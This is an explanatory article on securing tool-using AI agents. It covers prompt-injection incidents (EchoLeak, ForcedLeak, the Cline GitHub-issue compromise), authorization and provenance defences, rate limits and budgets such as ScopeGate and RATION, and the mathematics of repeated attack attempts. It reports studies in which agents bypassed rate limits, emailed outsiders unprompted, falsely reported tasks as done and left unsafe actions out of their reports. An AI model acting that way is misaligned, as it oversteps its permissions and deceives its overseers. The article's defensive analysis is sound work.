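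Ordinary language also makes the confusion harder to remove. Tymshare's engineers could find the places where the compiler wrote to a file, but an agent may treat any sentence as a request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, since they may never be able to eliminate it.

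Hardy's idea still limits the harm. If Dana's session can reset only her password and send the new one only to her registered phone, the stranger can't receive it. The stranger might still trigger a reset she didn't want.

### A hidden instruction in an email

When Dana asks for help and the agent reads the false IT email, Dana is the caller, and she and the stranger are both drivers. The log would show her login, a mailbox search, a payroll lookup, a reset and an outgoing message, all under her name. An investigator could find the stranger only if the log also included the text the model read.

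*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. Dana's mailbox matters to both records because she needs permission to open it and it is a source of untrusted text. Most access logs cover only the passing of authority. David C suggests logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output. That would identify the email, but it would also mean storing a great deal of private correspondence.

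Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an email could steer a production system. The attacker needed no access to Copilot, only the ability to email an employee who used it (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Copilot put outside email into the same context as the employee's internal files, and its answers could make the employee's software contact an outside server without a click. Together, these two design errors let a stranger extract internal company data by sending an email. Microsoft's prompt injection filter missed the test email.

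Researchers at Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider could steer the product, but not that anyone suffered a loss.

### A public form that starts the agent

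Suppose the company adds a public form for former employees who need old payslips, and each submission automatically starts the helpdesk agent. The caller is the form program, which presents its own valid credential, and the driver is whoever filled in the form. The gateway authenticates the form program correctly, but this doesn't identify the driver. The log would show the form program's account for every submission, perhaps with a network address and whatever name the person typed.

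ForcedLeak, a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, also involved a public form, but the form didn't start the agent. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* explains that the text planted in the form took effect when staff later asked the agent about the sales lead. The caller was therefore an employee, as in Dana's case. When a trigger starts the agent automatically, there is no employee who might notice an odd answer.

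An attack on Cline, a widely used AI coding tool, involved an automatic trigger and caused harm. Cline used an agent to sort the issues on its public GitHub page, where anyone with a GitHub account could file one. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) traces the attack to the title of one issue, which the agent treated as an instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker reportedly combined the injected instruction with a weakness in Cline's automated build system to obtain credentials for publishing new versions of the tool.

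On 17 February 2026, someone used a Cline publishing credential to release a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The release was available for roughly eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Cline withdrew it and revoked the credential the same day. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked. The underlying design error was letting an agent that any stranger could start run where it could affect software publishing.

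### A shared channel with members of unequal rank

Suppose the helpdesk agent is in a chat channel with a contractor, the head of IT and Dana. At 9:00 the contractor writes that all reset confirmations should be copied to him. At 10:00 Dana asks for a reset. The caller is Dana, or the chat program if it presents only its own credential. The drivers include the contractor, because his message is still in the agent's context. A log of the 10:00 request would show Dana or the chat program, so an investigator would have to read back an hour to find the contractor.

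Everyone in this channel has logged in, but that doesn't ensure the model gives the contractor's sentence the right weight. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model interfaces tested have a single role for "the user". Software has to write each person's name into the text, so the model must work out each person's rank from the same text that contains their requests.

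Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one test, the model had to protect confidential information, such as a salary database, while authorized and unauthorized people asked about it, some falsely claiming permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a single check may still leak information later in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on helping people entitled to answers. GLM-5.3 had the best balance of the newer models, scoring 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on helping authorized people. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shared assistant needs authorization checks outside the model.

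*Harness-MU* (2026) gives its planning model each user's authorization as an established fact, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the conversation. The prompt instructs the model not to grant access to unauthorized users. The model might not follow that instruction, so it would be safer for ordinary code to withhold the data as well.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran live agents on Discord, a chat service. Each agent shared a server with its owner and sometimes with other people and agents. Some agents complied with people who were not their owners, and one case study concerns someone posing as an owner. The researchers were looking for weaknesses rather than sampling ordinary use, so the study gives no failure rate.

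### A request from another company's agent

Suppose an agent at the company's payroll provider asks the helpdesk agent to unlock Dana's account. The person steering the provider's agent might be a clerk at the provider, or someone who planted text in a document that the agent read. Either way, the helpdesk's log would show a valid request from the provider, and only the provider's records could show what prompted it.

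Agent2Agent, a common protocol for such requests, lets an agent present a signed card describing itself. Wei and Xiong note that the card establishes who the other agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that a delegating agent passes on. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that a powerful agent may accept a forged message from a weaker agent that an attacker has compromised. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a similar risk inside one company, where a private agent holds a confidential memo about a takeover bid. An ordinary employee can't contact that agent, but a shared agent can, and the employee can try to persuade the shared agent to fetch the memo's contents.

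*Delegation Without Trust* would require cryptographic proof linking each agent's authority to a human who granted it. The helpdesk could then refuse an unlock that no authorized person at the provider had delegated. But if a clerk had delegated unlocking in general, and a planted document led the agent to pick Dana's account, the chain of proof would still be intact, because it would only show who granted the authority, not who decided how to use it.

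### Accepting triggers only from known senders

The simplest defense is to let only known people start the agent. This would have kept strangers from triggering Cline's agent, but it would also have stopped the agent from sorting most of the public's bug reports, which was its job. It would also keep former employees from using the payslip form, since they no longer have accounts. And it doesn't protect against the false IT email, because Dana starts that session herself.

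An agent that takes instructions through a messaging service also needs to check who sent them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 35 security advisories about the software that connects OpenClaw to messaging services such as Slack and WhatsApp. In 13 of them, an attacker could get around the list of allowed senders because it relied on identity details that can change on the messaging service. A helpdesk should therefore match the permanent account number that the chat service assigns, never a display name. Another ten involved missing or inconsistent checks that a message came from the service. The remaining 12 concerned leaks and injected content in connections that had passed authentication.

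### Labelling content by origin

An operator can mark each piece of text with its source. In the weaker form of this defence, only the model uses the label. Software wraps an email, for example, in markers that identify it as outside content, and the operator uses the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. Reddy and Gujral recommend this among their remedies for EchoLeak. David C agrees that marking data makes injection harder, but the model may still follow the marked text.

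In the stronger form, ordinary code enforces the label. If the software records that the second address in Dana's session came from an outside email, a rule can block sending passwords to any address with that origin, whatever the model decides. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper's design moves permission and information-flow checks outside the model.

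Labels have to stay attached when content is summarised or copied, which is difficult. If the agent summarises ten emails and one came from outside, the cautious choice is to label the whole summary as outside content. After a few such steps, almost everything in the session may carry that label. An internal email that quotes an outside one also needs the label, even though the mail system will record an employee as the sender.

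### Cutting permissions after untrusted content

David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do. The rule applies the driver's permissions as well as the caller's, a check that the confused deputy definition lacked.

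Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Podala Narasimha adopts, is less strict. Under this rule, a session is dangerous when the agent reads text from outsiders, can reach private data or powerful tools, and can send information out or change something. The rule allows any two of these conditions and requires human approval for all three. The helpdesk agent meets all three as soon as it opens an outside email, because it can already reset accounts and send messages. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates for the framework that includes this rule.

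The strict rule would often block useful work. If Dana asks the agent to read an email from the outside payroll provider and then reset her account, the session would lose the power to do the reset. A second model with no tools could instead read the email and fill in a short form with fixed choices, such as which system the email concerns. A stranger might still cause the wrong choice but couldn't supply an address. The restriction must also apply to any later session that reads the agent's saved notes, or the agent could read the planted text again with full permissions.

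### Asking the user before serious actions

A confirmation request gives Dana a chance to stop the reset. As with the ServiceNow flaw, the request has to reach the right person through a channel the impostor doesn't control. It must also describe the action accurately. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. So the gateway should write the request from the actual tool call, including the address that will receive the password, rather than from the agent's description.

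Asking for confirmation too often is another problem. If two thousand staff each approve three actions a day, that makes 30,000 approvals in a five-day week. If one request a week is malicious, the other 29,999 prompts are harmless, and many people will stop reading them. The operator should keep confirmations for actions that are rare and hard to undo. For an agent that starts automatically, the operator also has to name someone to ask for confirmation, other than the person who filled in the form.

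### Checking each tool call outside the model

Some checks don't depend on the user paying attention or on knowing who wrote what. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that three popular toolkits for building agents control which tools an agent may use by default, but don't check whether the specific values in a call are authorized. An agent allowed to change a payout account could change it to anyone's. This matters most with cheap models. In a related test of 27 models, those designed for low cost attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the flagships. The planted text presented the action as part of the user's task, which probably explains why these rates are so much higher than those in the public contest.

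Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate compares each call with a policy that the operator wrote and the model can't change. It checks that the tool is on the list, that values such as account numbers are approved and that any payment is below a ceiling. Some tools also require a key that guards against repeated calls. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. None of 48 prepared attempts to get around it succeeded. In a 40-round test, an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal and adapted, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized calls.

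These are among the strongest results of 2026 for a defence of this kind, though the payments were simulated and a single model did the adapting. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. With only ten calls, even if they were a random sample of real requests, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Kodathala's payee list, which works on the same principle, did hinder legitimate work.

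ScopeGate governs tool calls but not the text that the agent shows its user. EchoLeak sent data out through Copilot's answer, so a check on tool calls alone would have missed it. Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak does cover that route, because Salesforce's agents can now send output only to web addresses on a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce also had to regain control of an expired domain, because a trusted list is safe only while the company controls the addresses on it.

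## Rate limits: what to count when one request becomes many actions

ScopeGate and Salesforce's trusted list check one action at a time, but a session can also do harm through a series of actions that would each pass such a check. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, and one restart does little harm, but constant restarts keep the service unavailable. To prevent this, the operator has to count the agent's actions.

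### The token bucket

The token bucket is a common way to limit how fast a caller may send requests. Each caller has a bucket that holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Every request uses one token, and the gateway refuses requests while the bucket is empty. These tokens are permits, unrelated to access tokens or to the text tokens that a language model reads and writes.

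In T minutes, a caller can spend at most the B tokens in a full bucket plus the rT tokens that arrive in the meantime:

requests admitted ≤ B + rT

If B is 20 and r is 10 a minute, the gateway admits at most 20 + 10 × 60 = 620 requests in an hour. After a quiet morning, Dana could send twenty messages at once, then one every six seconds. B controls the size of a burst, and r controls the total over a longer period. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook, shows the same bound as a graph in which a caller's running total never rises more than B above a straight line with slope r.

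The token bucket method comes from computer networking. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997), an internet standard, uses the bucket's size to calculate how long data might wait in a queue. Each packet uses up tokens in proportion to its size. A router can measure that size when the packet arrives, but a gateway has no equivalent measure for a message to an agent.

A fixed window is simpler. The gateway counts requests in each clock hour and then starts again from zero. With a limit of 600 an hour, a caller could send 600 requests at 9:59 and another 600 at 10:00. The token bucket above would admit at most 40 in those two minutes.

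The name "leaky bucket" covers two methods. In one, each request adds water to a bucket that drains steadily, and the gateway refuses any request that would make it overflow. With matching settings, this admits exactly the same requests as a token bucket. The other method is a queue that releases requests at a steady pace, so it allows no bursts. If Dana sent twenty messages at once and the queue released one every six seconds, the last would wait almost two minutes. The steady pace may suit a fragile payroll system, but the delay would annoy someone using a chat window.

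### One message, thousands of text tokens

If each of those 620 requests can trigger 40 tool calls, the limit permits 24,800 actions an hour. The gateway counts the requests correctly, but the payroll and ticket systems have to handle the resulting actions.

The amount of text grows even faster than the number of actions. Each time the model chooses a step, it rereads its whole context, including every earlier tool call and result. If each step adds c text tokens, the model reads c at the first step, 2c at the second, and so on. Over n steps it reads

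c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n + 1)/2

With c = 2,000 and n = 40, the model reads 1.64 million text tokens for one message. For a task of 80 steps, it would read 6.48 million, nearly four times as many. If all 620 messages ran to 40 steps, it would read about a billion text tokens in an hour.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same formula and compares it with an agent whose context stays at a fixed size W, which reads only nW tokens over n steps. If W is 20,000, forty steps take 800,000 text tokens, about half as many as before, and the difference grows as the session gets longer. To keep the context at that size, the software has to drop or summarise older material, and it may lose the labels that show which text came from outside.

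These totals don't allow for caching, in which the provider stores the model's work on the unchanged start of the context and reuses it at the next step. With perfect caching, the model in the forty-step example would process only 80,000 text tokens from scratch and reuse its work on the other 1.56 million. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that cached text makes up much of what looping agents read, but that reuse fell to 1% or lower in applications that rearrange their context at every step, such as research agents. Two agents can therefore read the same number of text tokens and cost very different amounts, so an operator who wants to control costs should also count spending.

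The eventual total is also hard to predict, so *TokenCast* (2026) proposes revising the forecast while the agent runs. It does this from the number of calls and the growth of the input so far, without asking a language model for an estimate. The raw figures are easy to get from agents' own usage records, from which *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) extracted the number of text tokens, the cost and the types of action for each round.

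### Units and keys

Every rate limit has a unit, which is what the gateway counts, and a key, which determines which count goes up. The units worth considering for an agent are requests, text tokens, tool calls, money, simultaneous sessions and irreversible actions. The usual keys are the network address, the user, the session, the agent and the tool. The table shows the most useful pairs of unit and key.

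| Unit and key | Harm it bounds | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per network address | A flood from one machine before anyone logs in | Callers with many addresses; it may also block a whole office that shares one |
| Requests per user | One person flooding the agent with messages | The work that each message sets off |
| Text tokens per user | One person using up the shared model capacity | Harmful actions that need little text, such as deleting a record |
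| Tool calls per session | A loop within one conversation | A caller who opens a new session; a single bad call |
| Tool calls per tool | Overload of the system behind the tool | One user taking everyone else's share |
| Money per user | A large bill from one person's tasks | Harm that costs nothing, such as leaking a file |
| Money per agent | A large bill from a faulty agent | Which user or document caused it |
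| Simultaneous sessions per user | Many long tasks running in parallel | One task that runs all night |
| Irreversible actions per user | The number of accounts that one login can damage | The first bad action; anything the agent only reads |
| Irreversible actions per agent | Total damage across the company | One user's session stopping the agent for everyone |

Counting by network address is useful mainly before login. After that, counting by user is usually better, although someone with several accounts gets several allowances. An operator can also combine keys, such as user and action, to allow each user three account resets a day.

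To count irreversible actions, the operator has to decide which actions are irreversible. An agent can reopen a ticket it closed by mistake, but it can't recall an email to a stranger. A password reset can do lasting harm even though IT can reset the password again, because an intruder may have used the first new password in the meantime. Du and colleagues use a broader category that is easier to apply. They count any tool call that changes data or contacts an outside party, and have a language model classify the tools beforehand.

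### Amazon's AgentCore gateway

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added rate limits to AgentCore, its gateway for agents, models and tools. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the operator chooses one or more keys, such as the user ID in the access token or the name of a tool, and sets a rate for each value. A request must pass every limit that applies to it. A rate of zero blocks a caller, and changes take effect within 30 seconds.

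AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists three units: requests per second or minute, text tokens per minute, and simultaneous connections. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains that the third is necessary because a request counts as one whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds. The gateway counts text tokens by estimating the length of the input, deducting that estimate from the allowance, and correcting the figure after the model has answered. Callers can exceed the limit until the correction is made.

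One of AWS's examples limits each caller to 300 requests and 50,000 text tokens a minute. If an agent resends its whole history with each request and adds 2,000 text tokens at each step, its first seven steps would exceed the token limit if they fell within a minute, while using only seven of the 300 requests. From the 26th step onwards, a single request would exceed the token limit. A limit on text tokens is therefore hardest on long sessions, even if the agent is working slowly and properly.

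AWS also describes a group of users who share a limit of 100 requests a minute. If one person sends 80, everyone else has to share the remaining 20. To prevent this, AWS adds a second limit of 20 a minute for each person. These per-user limits also cover the agent's tool calls if it makes them with a delegated access token. Otherwise the operator has to set a separate limit for the agent.

A caller who matches none of the gateway's entries has no limit except AWS's own quotas, so the operator needs a catch-all entry. The gateway also fails open, which means it lets a request through if the rate limit service is down or if it can't work out whose count to use. AWS warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. Failing open is reasonable when the purpose is to share capacity fairly, but it is the wrong choice for a cap on password resets, where the operator should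 add a check that refuses any reset it can't count.

The gateway limits requests only per second or per minute, so an operator who allows one reset a minute allows up to 1,440 a day.

### Budgets

A budget caps the total that a session may do or spend, however slowly, and unlike a token bucket it doesn't refill. If the helpdesk agent gets stuck in a loop and calls the ticket system every ten seconds, it makes six calls a minute. A limit of ten a minute would never stop it, and it would make 8,640 calls in a day. A budget of 100 tool calls would stop it in about 17 minutes. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a guide to one of the company's toolkits, describes both a hard cap on tool calls and a token bucket for work that comes in bursts.

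The gateway can enforce a budget only if it keeps a record of what the session has already done, and many permission systems don't. Cedar, a policy language from AWS, evaluates each request separately and always gives the same answer to the same request. This makes its decisions easier to audit, InfoQ (2026) reports, but Cedar can't express a rule such as "stay under a running total". AWS has since built Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can use a session's history. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count earlier actions or add up their values, so an operator could let an agent issue refunds until they total $500.

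Each of these rules covers at most the previous 24 hours, so a session that runs for several days can use its full allowance more than once. AWS also warns that the caller supplies the session identifier and that a new session starts a new count. The helpdesk should therefore use an identifier that its own software creates and also set a daily limit on each user.

### RATION: taking the budget from the request

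Somebody still has to choose the limits, and a total of $500 may be far too high for one task and too low for another. RATION, which Du and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University published in October 2026, takes limits from the user's request where it can.

Suppose Dana asks an agent to pay three suppliers, no more than $200 each and $500 altogether. Before the agent starts, RATION uses a language model to turn her request into rules that limit who can be paid, the size of each payment, and the total. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against these rules. If the agent has paid out $450 and tries to send another $150, RATION blocks the payment because it would exceed the total limit, even though it is within the per-payment limit. An invoice with planted instructions can't raise either limit, because RATION wrote the rules before the agent opened the invoice.

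Most requests, such as Dana's request for the helpdesk to fix her login, don't include a limit on tool calls. RATION sets limits using records of harmless runs of similar tasks. It allows the tools that appeared in those runs and sets thresholds for tool calls, for calls that change data or contact outsiders, and for text tokens. Each threshold is at the 95th percentile, meaning about 95% of the past runs stayed within it.

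RATION enforces these thresholds less strictly than the rules from the request. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the list. When a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 40 tool calls rises to 60 after one hold and to more than 2,300 after ten. An agent that keeps insisting will get through, so only the stated totals are strict caps. For systems with a person present, Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead.

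RATION was tested against prompt injection on four benchmarks. The largest, DTap, covers 14 kinds of work and uses attacks developed by an automated attacker.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks without RATION | Successful attacks with RATION | Harmless tasks completed without RATION | Harmless tasks completed with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
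| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

In DTap's customer service tasks, which are the closest to a helpdesk, successful attacks fell from 40.6% to 4.0%, while the agent's completion rate for harmless tasks fell only from 94.4% to 92.5%. In the medical tasks, successful attacks fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%. Another defence, which fixes a short list of tools at the start, allowed fewer attacks on DTap than RATION did (11.2%), but its agent completed only 29% of harmless tasks.

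The DTap result is the best guide to current systems. On the other three benchmarks, Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an old model that is easy to attack. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence, so RATION could have prevented few further attacks there. On DTap, they tested GPT-5.4 and four other models, and attacks on the customer service tasks succeeded less often with RATION for all five.

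Du and colleagues also measured successful attacks as they switched on RATION's parts one at a time. On AgentDyn, rules about single actions reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding total limits reduced them to 9.1%, then the tool list to 5.9% and the thresholds to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the total limits helped only slightly (17.2% to 14.7%) and the thresholds didn't help. Most of the protection came from checks on single calls, much like those in ScopeGate, and the value of the running totals varied greatly with the task.

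Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. The automated attackers succeeded only by altering the tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. After the researchers protected the descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2%. In one of these attacks, the agent looked up a bill correctly and then told the user the wrong amount, which no limit on tool calls could have prevented.

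RATION also assumes that whoever writes the request is honest. This is reasonable when Dana writes it, but strangers can submit requests through the public payslip form and could ask for whatever limits they liked. The operator would have to set the budget for the agent that handles that form.

### Agents that retry after a refusal

A conventional program that receives a 429 error is usually written to wait and try again. An agent may instead look for another way to finish the task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated everyday errors, including missing files and rate limits, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user.

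Some of the agents tried to get around rate limits. In 72 rate-limited runs with GPT-5, the researchers recorded 44 instances of an agent planning or trying to bypass an access restriction. The number depended heavily on the software around the model. With the same model, there were 2 instances in 18 runs with OpenAI's Codex and 17 in 18 with a research agent called HAL. In one case, an agent that had hit a rate limit searched ever more widely, found the site owner's address and sent an unsolicited email asking for the file.

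Du and colleagues repeated the rate limit test with GPT-5.4 and counted only unsafe actions that succeeded. These occurred in 2 of 18 runs without a defence and in none with RATION, a difference too small to show much. RATION did better when web pages were missing, where unsafe runs fell from 10 of 12 to none.

The simplest remedy is to keep routine refusals away from the model. If the ticket system requires a thirty-second pause, the software around the agent can wait and then resend the same call. If the wait would be too long, the software can end the task and tell Dana why. Handling retries in software also saves money, because the model would otherwise reread its context for each one. An agent with 40,000 tokens of context would read at least 400,000 more over ten failed retries.

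A second remedy is to count refused calls. RATION leaves blocked and held calls out of its tool-call totals, so an agent can propose the same forbidden call repeatedly without using up that allowance. The agent's text tokens still add up, which is a good reason to count both tokens and calls. AgentCore counts refused requests because it applies rate limits before it checks permissions. This restrains a persistent agent, but if the agent shares a bucket with other people, its refused requests also use up their capacity. AWS recommends a rate of zero for callers whom the permission check would refuse.

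The operator should count actions by target system as well as by tool. Otherwise an agent that has used up its allowance on one tool can switch to another that reaches the same records. A cruder option is to stop any run that goes on too long. Jha and colleagues found that errors made runs two to three times longer and that unsafe runs were longer than the others. In their preliminary test, such a cut-off prevented unsafe behaviour but left many tasks unfinished.

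### Honest users who reach the limit

At the end of the quarter, Dana asks the agent to close 400 duplicate tickets. This is legitimate work, but judged only by the number of actions, it looks like a runaway loop. Any limit low enough to catch unusual behaviour will also catch some legitimate work.

By default, RATION sets each threshold so that up to 5% of harmless past runs exceed it, and with three thresholds the share could reach 15%. If two thousand staff each start one task a day, RATION might interrupt as many as 300 harmless tasks daily. That is tolerable if the agent only has to reconsider before continuing. If the gateway ended those tasks instead, the helpdesk could get as many as 300 complaints a day. Soft limits therefore suit tool calls and text tokens, where the likely harm is a larger bill, and hard limits suit actions that nobody can undo.

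For a large job, Dana could ask for a larger budget in advance. Her manager might approve 400 ticket closures for that day only, while the limit on account resets stays at three. This is safer than permanently raising everyone's limit to meet one person's need. A forecast like TokenCast's could also warn her early that the job will probably run out of budget.

Where the agent stops also matters. If the budget runs out after the agent has reset Dana's password but before it has sent her the new one, she is locked out. The gateway should check that enough budget remains for both steps before it allows the first.

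When an agent uses a website outside the company, there is no manager who can approve an exception to the rate limit. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that agents acting for people should have the same right of access as those people, and that websites should identify agents and limit their rate instead of blocking them. The right limit is hard to set. An agent comparing prices at one shop might open forty pages in a minute for a single customer, so a limit based on how fast people read would stop it partway through an ordinary purchase.

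## Rate limits as a defence against repeated attempts

Rate limits control an agent's load and bills. They also improve security, because an attack that rarely works may still succeed if the attacker can keep trying. A stranger might guess passwords until one opens Dana's account, or send emails with planted instructions until the helpdesk agent obeys one. If the operator caps the number of tries, the attacker is less likely to succeed.

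### The chance of success after many tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with chance p and that no try affects the next. One try fails with chance 1 − p, so N tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeds 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

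If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker allowed N tries has a chance of about N × p of succeeding at least once, as long as N is much smaller than 1/p. Halving the limit in this range roughly halves the risk. Halving a loose limit achieves almost nothing. At p = 1%, a cut from 1,000 tries to 500 only lowers the attacker's chance from nearly 100% to 99.3%. To keep the chance below 5%, the operator could allow five tries at p = 1%, or 51 at p = 0.1%. A limit that protects capacity can therefore be much too loose to stop repeated attempts. The token bucket that admits 620 requests in an hour would give an attacker with p = 1% a 99.8% chance of success in that time.

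A rate limit also caps N only for a given period. Five tries a day add up to 150 in a month, and at p = 1% the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. The delay still has some value because each extra try gives the defender another chance to notice, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) points out.

### When targets differ

The formula also assumes that every target is equally easy to break. Suppose instead that half of them can never be broken and the other half give way 2% of the time. The average p is still 1%, but the chance of success against a randomly chosen target after 100 tries is now

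½ × (1 − 0.98^100) = 43%

rather than 63%. After ten tries the two cases are almost the same (9.1% and 9.6%), but in the mixed case no number of tries can raise the chance above 50%. Once the weak targets have given way, further tries are wasted on the strong ones. If tries are independent, any mixture of targets gives a result no higher than the formula gives for their average p. This is little comfort to an operator whose own agent is one of the weak targets, since 100 tries would break it 87% of the time.

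Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, contains evidence of such differences. An automated attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine of them should have had at least one success, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of 40 scenarios had at least one success, compared with the 27 expected if all were equally vulnerable. Some of this clustering may have arisen because the attacker reused whatever had worked, but in most scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

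### Prompt injection success by number of tries

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how often attacks succeeded after one try and after many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give figures for two older Claude models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests agents that use a web browser. Gray Swan, a security company, built the benchmarks that bear its name in the table. The last column shows what the formula would give if every try had the same chance of success as the first.

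| Model and test | First try | After more tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |
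| Claude Sonnet 5, *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.7% after up to 64 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.2% after up to 64 | 27% |

Most of the measured figures are below the formula's, as expected when targets differ. (The figures for Fable 5.1 are too rounded to tell.) The exception is GPT-5.5, whose measured figure is more than twice the formula's. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker first tried a fixed text and then revised it in response to what the agent did, and the revisions helped greatly against GPT-5.5. The formula can therefore be too high or too low, and an operator can't tell which from the first-try rate alone.

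The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded in 40.6% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 81.4% against GPT-5.5, compared with 7.9% and 28.5% for attacks that had to change something in an application. This suggests that a persistent attacker would find it easier to make a helpdesk agent tell Dana something false than to make it reset her account.

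A published p depends on the attacks and scenarios used in the test as well as on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, about a ninth of the rate in the table, where the attacks were stronger. Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 between July and September 2026, and Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 tries 4.8% of the time on the larger version. On the same version, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

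The skill of the attacker makes a large difference too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full budget of 320. A constant chance per try would have raised the share only to about 26%, so the later tries were probably better than the early ones. When three weaker Gemini models were the attackers, Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the complete product may do better.

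Some attackers need only a few tries. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that successful jailbreaks of frontier models usually came within the first one or two revisions, and that further revisions added little. A limit of ten tries would stop few such attacks, so the operator would have to make the first tries less likely to work or restrict what a successful attack can do.

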